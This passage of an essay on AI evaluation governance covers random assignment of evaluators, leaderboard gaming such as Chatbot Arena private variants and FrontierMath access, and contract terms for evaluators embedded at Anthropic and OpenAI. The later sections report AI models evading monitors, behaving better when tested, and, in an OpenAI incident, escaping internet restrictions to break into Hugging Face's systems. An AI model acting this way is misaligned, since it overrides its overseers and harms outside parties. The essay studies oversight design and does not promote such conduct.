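Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after waiting three years for court approval, but had not started on-site back-checks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes, helped pay for the experiment. The board's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening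 third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This is a real improvement, but the 80 percent figure comes from the full package.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked into the scheme and did not adopt it. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign registered environmental auditors at random. But the rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines, so some owners may still choose their own auditors.

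A lottery would probably bring a smaller improvement in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. There is also no sign that AI evaluators invent results on anything like Gujarat's scale. The improvement would probably come mainly from ending the advantage that lenient evaluators have in getting hired.

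### Two attempts in finance

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers from choosing who first rated their structured products, such as the mortgage securities that had just collapsed. Under the amendment, proposed by Senator Al Franken, a new board under the SEC would have assigned a rating agency to each product. Representatives of investors would have held most of the seats, with at least one seat for issuers and one for the agencies. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation and taken past accuracy into account, but it could not have asked issuers which agency they preferred. Issuers could still have bought more favorable ratings afterwards, though they could not have hidden a bad first rating.

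Opponents argued that guaranteed work would give the agencies less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating. When the House and Senate merged their bills into the Dodd-Frank Act, they replaced the amendment with a requirement that the SEC study the idea. If the SEC then judged an assignment system necessary or appropriate, it was to set one up, using Franken's version unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment rule.

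The worry about quality is reasonable, but the amendment addressed it by letting the board send more work to agencies whose ratings proved accurate. This would be harder in AI, where a verdict that a model is safe may never be clearly tested. An AI assignment body would have to judge evaluators on their methods and on repeat measurements. The worry about government approval also applies to AI, but any licensing scheme raises it, with or without assignment. To keep assignment from dying the way the amendment did, legislators who want it should write it into the law with a start date, because a regulator that may decline to act after a study often will.

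Britain went less far, but its system works. When the Financial Conduct Authority orders a "skilled person" review, it can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm choose one, subject to the regulator's approval. The regulator defines the review's scope, so the firm cannot steer the reviewer away from the problem that prompted the review.

Requiring approval of a firm's nominee keeps out reviewers who are unqualified or obviously conflicted. It doesn't remove the bias that comes from letting the firm choose, because a firm that could get any of five reviewers approved can still nominate the most lenient. Direct appointment gives the choice to the regulator, which may also prefer a particular finding, especially if the review could show that its earlier supervision failed.

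Kalkar and colleagues propose applying this model to disputes over an evaluation's findings. A "skilled IVO panel" of one or more qualified evaluators would give a further opinion, with a scope and budget that someone independent had approved. The fund administrator would select the panel, so the company could not choose evaluators it expected to give a more favorable opinion.

### Who chooses AI evaluators now

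Developers choose their own evaluators, with few exceptions. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that its members engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking into account the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. These criteria are sensible, but the developer applies them, and an outsider cannot tell whether it rejected an evaluator for lacking skill or for being too strict.

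The Forum lists three purposes for outside assessments. Confirmation checks whether the developer's own tests and conclusions hold up. Robustness work tests the same safety claims by different methods. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for instance in biological weapons. Only supplementation clearly belongs under the developer's control, because the specialists are helping it do its own testing. When the developer wants the public or a regulator to rely on a result as independent, someone else should choose the evaluator.

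Kalkar and colleagues would have an allocation committee choose the evaluator. Its members would be selected independently of the companies and the evaluators, serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they had one. Companies, evaluators and infrastructure suppliers could comment on an evaluation's technical requirements but could not vote on who carried it out.

Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The committee would first check each plan's technical quality, staffing and security, and compare prices only among bids that passed. It would also consider each bidder's experience with the people a system affects, available capacity, and results in earlier quality reviews. If several bidders qualified, the committee would choose among them by a transparent rotation or by a competition that did not favour incumbents or depend on price alone. The company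 could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

Having a committee choose the evaluator through competitive bidding is much better than letting developers choose. Its main weakness is that a committee weighing expertise, capacity and past performance can justify choosing almost any of several good bidders, so a losing bidder or a suspicious company has to trust the committee's motives. Rotation is more transparent, but a predictable rotation lets a company work out whose turn is coming and time its release to get the evaluator it prefers. With a lottery, nobody has to trust a committee's motives, and companies can't predict which evaluator they will get.

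### Whether a lottery wastes expertise

Good evaluators are scarce, which is the obvious objection to choosing them by lottery. The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. A random draw could give a biological weapons test to a team that specialises in cybersecurity, or a secret model to a group without secure computers. Even a qualified newcomer might spend weeks learning what last year's evaluator already knew.

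Drawing only from a list of evaluators qualified for the particular job solves most of this. Gujarat's experiment used a simple version of this approach. Only auditors the board had certified could take part, and each firm received plants to audit in proportion to its number of certified teams.

A lottery still wastes some expertise, because the evaluators on a list are not equally good. Suppose four qualified evaluators would catch 90, 80, 80 and 70 percent of dangerous abilities. A committee that always picked the best would catch 90 percent, while an equal lottery would catch 80 percent on average. The lottery is still better than letting a developer choose if the developer wants a quiet release, since it might pick the evaluator that catches 70 percent. Giving the best evaluator three tickets and the others one each raises the lottery's average to about 83 percent. The weights should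 come from a published rule, based for example on capacity or scores in past quality reviews.

With longer assignments, evaluators spend less time getting to know new developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor must spend time learning about a client, as financial auditors do. An AI evaluator could keep a developer for two years, or for one family of models, and then leave the draw for that developer for a while. But long terms also give evaluators time to become friends with the developer's staff. Gujarat's three-year limit is a reasonable maximum, and the developer should have no say in whether a term continues.

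A lottery cannot help when only one evaluator qualifies. The assigning body should then appoint that evaluator openly, explain why nobody else was eligible, and have a second outsider review the work. In some specialised fields this may be normal for years. The assigning body should not fill the list with weak evaluators just to make the draw look fair.

### An assignment procedure

The procedure below combines the allocation committee with a random draw. The committee judges who is eligible before anyone knows who will get the work, and the draw then selects from those eligible.

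1. **Define the job.** The committee publishes the risks to test, the skills and security required, the fee and the length of the assignment. The fee must cover the full cost of the work.
2. **Make the list.** Every licensed evaluator that meets those requirements and has the capacity goes on it. The committee gives written reasons to any that it leaves off.
3. **Hear objections before the draw.** The company may challenge a name only by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification. An evaluator left off the list may appeal. If the company could object after the draw, each successful objection would give it another chance at a lenient evaluator.
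4. **Publish the numbered list.** If some evaluators get extra tickets, the committee numbers the tickets instead and publishes the rule that set them.
5. **Draw in public.** The committee announces in advance which public random number it will use, such as the result of a national lottery on a given date. With six names and the number 4,817, dividing by six leaves a remainder of 5, so the fifth evaluator gets the job. A remainder of 0 would select the sixth. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which is not true of a draw inside private software.
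6. **Draw a reserve.** A second number selects an evaluator to take over if the first withdraws, or to repeat part of its work.
7. **Refuse redraws.** If the company withdraws the model and submits it again, perhaps under another name, the same evaluator returns. Otherwise the company could keep resubmitting until it drew someone lenient.
8. **Keep a public record.** It should show every draw, objection, withdrawal and unfinished evaluation, so that outsiders can check whether some evaluators get work, or lose it, more often than chance would explain.

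A developer could follow most of these steps without a new law. It could ask a university or a standards body to keep the list and make the draw, and it could sign a contract to accept the evaluator drawn. The contract should cover several releases, because otherwise a developer that drew a strict evaluator could go back to choosing its own for the next release.

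## Running a benchmark or leaderboard that competitors can trust

A benchmark maintainer has to treat all competitors alike, and its rankings influence which of them win customers and investors. The maintainer can bias a ranking without falsifying any scores, because ordinary decisions about access and timing also affect the result.

| Decision | How it can favour one company |
|---|---|
| Who owns the questions | The owner can decide who else may use them |
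| Who sees the questions | A developer can train on them, or use them to choose between versions of a model |
| Who may submit, and how often | A company with many tries can keep its luckiest score |
| Who runs the models | A developer that tests its own model can choose a flattering set-up |
| Which results to publish | A company that can withdraw a bad score has nothing to lose by trying |
| How rules change | A revision can help companies whose strengths the maintainer already knows |

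A model's score can change considerably depending on who runs the test. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model than Alejandro Cuadron got by running the test himself. In Reiter's view, OpenAI's adjustments to the set-up were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. A maintainer can prevent such disputes by running every model itself, with the same tools and computing budget, but it then has to pay for the computing, and no single set-up suits every model equally well.

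### FrontierMath, a test its sponsor could read

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems hard enough to take specialists hours or days. The solutions were not on the internet, so a high score should have reflected real ability. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25 percent, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. As the forum user bruce noted, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in an updated version of the FrontierMath paper dated the same day.

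After a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the connection, Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI could read the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
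- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for o3's.

The last term is the hardest to defend, because it let the sponsor decide when readers learned of its role. Readers didn't know for about six weeks. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

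OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* includes the objection that such a promise doesn't rule out other uses. For example, a developer could use the problems to check a model that grades reasoning steps, then use that grader to improve the model it submits. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. No public evidence contradicts the denial, but neither OpenAI's rivals nor Epoch AI could verify it, because the holdout set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score.

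Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset, and tell contributors about them before they took part. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The gap between this score and OpenAI's score from its December test is not evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. OpenAI also paid for a harder tier of 50 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 20 of them from OpenAI.

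These changes mostly fix the secrecy but do less about the unequal access. OpenAI still receives the statements of the original holdout problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Google cannot read the commissioned problems unless OpenAI agrees, so OpenAI can study the test more closely than its competitors can, even if it never trains on it. Epoch AI can fairly reply that it approached several possible funders and that a test this expensive might not exist without OpenAI's money. But a better contract would have left ownership of the problems with Epoch AI and given every developer the same small sample.

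### Chatbot Arena and the private variants

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the names LMArena and Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of paired contests. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is, ignoring ties,

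1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that companies could test unreleased versions of a model under codenames, see the scores privately and publish only the score of the version they released. It counted 27 such variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that read images was included. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.

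The researchers couldn't see how Meta's variants had scored, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere without telling the maintainers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

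The paper also found that some companies received far more of the site's data than others. Each vote also gives the developer a real user's request. Google's and OpenAI's models took part in up to 34 percent of a day's votes, while those of Reka, a start-up, never exceeded 3.3 percent. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 percent combined.

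In an experiment with a fixed training budget, raising the Arena's share of a model's training data from 0 to 70 percent lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its own model appeared too rarely. They disclosed this. The maintainers answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and several of their points are good:

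- The identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise.
- The researchers had simulated the benefit of private testing with an arbitrary amount of variation between models. LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks as new votes arrive. (The paper's own figures for the simulation conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives 50 points from 20.)
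- ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there may not carry over to human voters.
- Any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Counting models that read images, Cohere had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

But a company exploits noise when it submits several variants and keeps the best score, so the overlap doesn't answer the criticism. The claim of equal access is also weaker than it looks. LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, but it promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants. A small developer reading the old rules might not have realised this was allowed.

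The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about labels. LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8 percent, saying the share was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding their open-weight models raises it to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's.

### What 27 tries are worth

If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will exceed their true score by an average of about two standard deviations of noise. On the Arena's scale, the standard deviation after *v* votes is roughly 347/√*v* points when opponents are evenly matched. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the site's minimum, and about 6 after 3,000.

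| Variants tried | Average excess after 1,000 votes each | Average excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the same method gives 14 points, close to LMArena's estimate of 11. A 22-point gain raises a model's win rate by only about 3 percentage points, but it can still move the model up several places where scores are close together.

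New votes reduce the excess. If the winning variant collects 3,000 votes after release and the site averages them with the original 1,000, an excess of 22 points falls to about 5.5. If the site discards the original votes, the excess disappears.

Real variants differ in quality, however, so some of the gain lasts. Suppose the noise and the variants' true scores both follow bell curves, with spreads *σ* and *τ*. The best of 27 variants will then appear about 2√(*τ*² + *σ*²) points better than the average one, and a share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead is real. When *τ* and *σ* are both 11 points, the apparent lead is 31 points, and about half of it remains however many new votes are added. Meta may have gained more if it used early results to improve later variants, or less if it chose its final version on other grounds.

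LMArena regards the lasting part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if voters reward what customers need, but a company can also find the variant that best suits voters' taste in style. Meta's public Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an "experimental" version customised to please human judges. It ranked second, while the version people could download ranked around 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that LMArena was changing its own policies.

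### A $3.1 billion referee

The leaderboard has since become a large business. Its founders incorporated in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month at a $600 million valuation, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that an October round valued it at $3.1 billion. It makes money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put sales at $100 million a year by June, eight months after the service launched.

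The Arena now ranks its own customers. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls the public leaderboard a charity in Latent Space's interview *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* and says companies cannot pay to get on or off it. This rules out the crudest favouritism. But according to Sacra, customers pay by the volume of votes and prompts. The company therefore earns more when developers test more, and a strict limit on private variants could reduce its sales. Its owners also have mixed interests. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which led the October round, have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

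The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fixes part of the problem. A model tested before release gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 case. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it. The company also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models quietly removed and only 47 listed as retired.

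Developers still have the best-of-*n* advantage because they may test as many variants as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score settles. They also receive users' conversations with their unreleased models. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited this sharing to 20 percent of the votes, but the current policy gives no figure.

### Test owners who also sell training data

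Private tests prevent leaks by hiding the questions from everyone except the owner. This works less well when the owner also sells training data to the companies it ranks, because it then has a reason to write questions that suit its clients. Scale AI sold training data written by experts it hired, and it also ran SEAL, a set of leaderboards with secret questions. Bansal and Maini point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI and Cohere were among Scale AI's customers.

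Bansal and Maini argue that bias can arise even if the owner is honest, because the same experts may write the training data and judge the test. They simulated this with two invented companies, one using GPT-4o as its experts and the other using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, then had both GPT-4o and Claude judge A's and B's responses to 805 new requests against each other.

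GPT-4o preferred model A to model B in 50.7 percent of comparisons, but Claude preferred it in only 39.1 percent. On an Arena-style scale, A led B by 7 points with GPT-4o as judge and trailed by 81 with Claude. Neither judge had seen the test questions in advance or had any reason to cheat, so the experiment shows that keeping questions secret is not enough for competitors to trust a benchmark. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only one pair of models, and AI judges may favour their own style more than human experts do.

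In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The shares carried no votes, so Meta did not formally control Scale AI, but several of Scale AI's customers reportedly cut back their business with it. Even if the scores on Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards stayed accurate, these customers had reason to worry, because a rival now owned nearly half of a company that knew what data they were buying.

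Bansal and Maini suggest that test owners publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate their evaluation staff from the rest of the business. Disclosure is easy, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An owner that sells training data should also use different experts for the test than for the data, and let an outsider hold the questions. Even then, a company that competes with Meta would have good reason to want a ranking from somebody else.

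### Fingerprinting the questions

A maintainer can prove that it did not change a secret test after seeing the results by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same SHA-256 string.

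1. The maintainer puts the questions, answer key, scoring code and rules for discarding faulty questions into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function.
3. It publishes the resulting string, the fingerprint, before testing any model.
4. After the test, an inspector runs the same calculation on the file and checks that the fingerprint matches. When the maintainer retires the test, it publishes the file so that anyone can check.

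The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If a maintainer fingerprinted a key of ten true-or-false answers without it, a rival could instantly try all 1,024 possible keys.

The maintainer can also fingerprint each question separately, then combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, an arrangement called a Merkle tree. If a company disputes one of 200 questions, the maintainer can prove that it was in the original test by revealing that question and eight fingerprints, while keeping the other 199 questions secret.

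If the maintainer later drops any questions, it should publish every model's score with and without them. A fingerprint cannot show whether the questions leaked or were any good, and the maintainer could still mark answers dishonestly unless the inspector also checks the marking.

The computing costs almost nothing, but the inspector's time costs more. The maintainer can also no longer correct mistakes quietly, so an honest maintainer will sometimes have to admit publicly that its test contained bad questions.

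### A holdout set that no developer has seen

A holdout set can reveal a leak if it is as hard as the rest of the test, so the maintainer should write all the questions together and assign some to the holdout at random. A third party with no stake in the ranking, such as a university or an industry consortium, then keeps the holdout questions and answers, runs each model on them, and publishes the result beside the model's score on the rest of the test. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has seen, that access may explain part of its score.

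The holdout has to be large to detect anything subtle. Suppose a model's true score is 25 percent on both parts of a 300-question test. With 50 questions held back, the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

A gap would have to reach about 13 points before it looked suspicious. Holding back 150 questions lowers that threshold to 10 points, so a leak would still have to be large to look suspicious. If each question cost $2,000 to write and check, those 150 would cost $300,000, not including the third party's fee.

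Running a test can also leak its questions. Most commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the developer receives every question the tester sends. A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply. Running the model on a neutral party's computer is safer, though a developer may refuse to hand over a secret model. The remaining option is to use each question once and keep paying for new ones.

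### Submission limits and compulsory publication

Singh and colleagues suggest that a developer test no more than three variants at a time. In the example with 1,000 votes each, going from 27 variants to three reduces the average excess from 22 points to 9. But a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the limit should cover everything it submits before a release, including entries from its subsidiaries. Developers would lose useful feedback, and a company preparing several products at once could fairly complain that the same limit was stricter for it than for a rival preparing one product.

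"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every private result. This would end selective reporting, but companies might stop submitting unreleased models rather than reveal their plans or failures. Users would then lose early access to those models, and the Arena would lose data and perhaps customers.

Delaying disclosure would remove most of that drawback. When a company releases a model, the site could publish the number of variants tested and all their scores, under codenames. If the model is never released, the site could publish this information after six months. The official score should count only votes cast after release. Collecting 3,000 votes would postpone a reliable ranking by days or weeks, depending on traffic, but that seems acceptable because it would remove the excess entirely.

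### Equal access and dated rule changes

To give developers equal access, the maintainer should let everyone enter, announce testing opportunities publicly, share the same sample of users' requests with every developer or with none, and publish how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues propose showing voters the pairs of models whose scores are least certain, regardless of who made them. This would be fairer than showing the leading models more often, but visitors who come for the best models would see them less. Sharing more data would also help more developers train their models for the test.

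They also suggest, as one option, retiring the lowest-scoring 30 percent of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately, which could create a new bias. If one group were stronger than another, the site would remove models from the stronger group that were better than some it kept in the weaker one. A single rule for every model would be easier to defend.

Rule changes need a public record, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a good start. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison. It explained that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation, and that it had corrected for both biases.

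Other entries show why a date and a reason are not enough. On 30 September the Arena changed its measure of how well models respond to correction so that it also rewarded getting things right the first time. The company explained that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old measure had missed. The change is sensible, but the company made it knowing who would benefit. The log also omits some changes, including one made between the policy dated 30 April 2026 and the current one, which restricted the leaderboard to "first-party" models available worldwide.

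A maintainer should announce each change, say, 30 days ahead, give the new rules a version number and publish scores under both versions for a while. If it applies a change to answers it has already seen, it should always show the old result too. The delay leaves known errors in place for a month and gives developers time to tune their models to the new rules. Running two versions also costs more. An urgent repair could take effect at once if someone outside the company confirms that it was urgent.

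## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

Even if an evaluator is chosen by lottery and funded by a levy, the company it evaluates still holds most of the evidence. The evaluator depends on the company for access to unreleased models, training records and staff, and their contract determines how much the evaluator may publish. The company can therefore influence the findings by restricting access or publication, without paying or threatening anyone.

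### How limits on access and wording change a finding

Suppose a model tries to evade its monitors in one of every 1,000 tasks it does inside the company. If an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen task records, the chance of finding at least one attempt is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The evaluator has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one attempt if it reads 500 records, and a 95 percent chance if it reads 3,000. But if every attempt occurred in one team's work and the company shares only the other teams' records, the chance is zero however many records the evaluator reads, and it would truthfully report that it had found no attempts.

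A contract can also give the company power over the text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October 2026, but did not. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording. Readers can't tell whether this process softened any criticism.

Editing and vetoes mislead readers in different ways. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an evaluator gives reassuring reports to 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. A reader of a reassuring report can then be 82 percent confident that the model is safe (0.9 ÷ 1.1). If the company is allowed to edit the reports and makes half of the critical ones reassuring, 95 percent of safe models and 60 percent of dangerous ones get reassuring reports, so the reader's confidence should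 fall to 61 percent (0.95 ÷ 1.55).

If the company instead vetoes half of the critical reports, the reassuring ones stay as reliable as before. But a missing report becomes alarming, because 89 percent of the models with missing reports are dangerous. Readers can infer this only if they know an evaluation took place. An evaluator who fears a veto may also soften a report in advance, which does the same damage as letting the company edit it.

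### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can attach a completed checklist to its report, so that readers learn the terms along with the findings. The standard deals with five subjects, and recent evaluations show why each matters:

- Access determines which models, data, documents and staff an evaluator can reach. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they could not query the model involved.
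- Time limits how far an evaluator can follow up a surprise. The same investigation had six days on site, and the evaluators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.
- Control of analysis means choosing the methods and writing the conclusions. An evaluator that runs only the tests a company suggests lacks this control, even if it scores them honestly.
- Conflicts of interest include simultaneous employment and family shareholdings. AEF-1's questions about them have the gaps that Bak-Coleman found, such as job offers and donors' investments.
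- Disclosure lets readers judge everything else. METR opened its early 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by stating that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Publishing the terms doesn't improve them. An evaluator with ten days and a few documents chosen by the company could complete the checklist accurately and still know very little.

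The Forum set higher demands in its letter of 18 September 2026, which concerns evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that stood to gain from the access they were requesting. The AI Evaluator Forum listed five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
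2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
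4. The company does not retaliate against unflattering findings, whether by suing or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The third condition is less strict than it looks, because "intellectual property" could cover almost everything about how a company trains its models. A company could satisfy the condition and still remove most of the evidence from a report.

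### The move inside the companies

Until 2026 most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model through an online connection, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses the damage a model could do while the company uses it internally, which may be for a long time before release. The risk also depends on the monitors and procedures around the model, which an outsider cannot inspect through an online connection. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

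In OpenAI's incident that summer, for example, models in internal testing got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In March 2026 a METR staff member worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

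Dario Amodei turned the experiment into a public commitment in September. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors followed.

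Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues describe the responses of xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as general support, which is a much weaker commitment. The Forum's letter also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the calls for embedding.

Companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording would allow anything from a brief test of one model to a permanent team with full access, so the terms of each company's contracts matter.

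### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff it admitted in October, but it can require them to redact sensitive information, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes.

METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving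 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although it could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models for this assessment, and hadn't asked to.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted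 information.

That table is valuable because it lets readers see where they have to take METR's word. But the redaction right is still too broad. A conclusion about an unreleased model is non-public information, so a less cooperative company could try to use the same wording to remove it. A contract should explicitly exempt conclusions from redaction.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but each evaluator has its own task.

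METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work may be useful, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent check.

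A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. An unusual clause in its agreement bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

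Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the system's logs show this, Apollo Research can publish it. If the logs are missing but OpenAI confirms that the monitor was off, Apollo Research can publish that too, with the statement attributed to OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn only that it declined to confirm something. The value of the clause depends on how specific the notice of that refusal can be. Readers would take "OpenAI would not attest to a statement about whether its monitors were running" as a serious warning, but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

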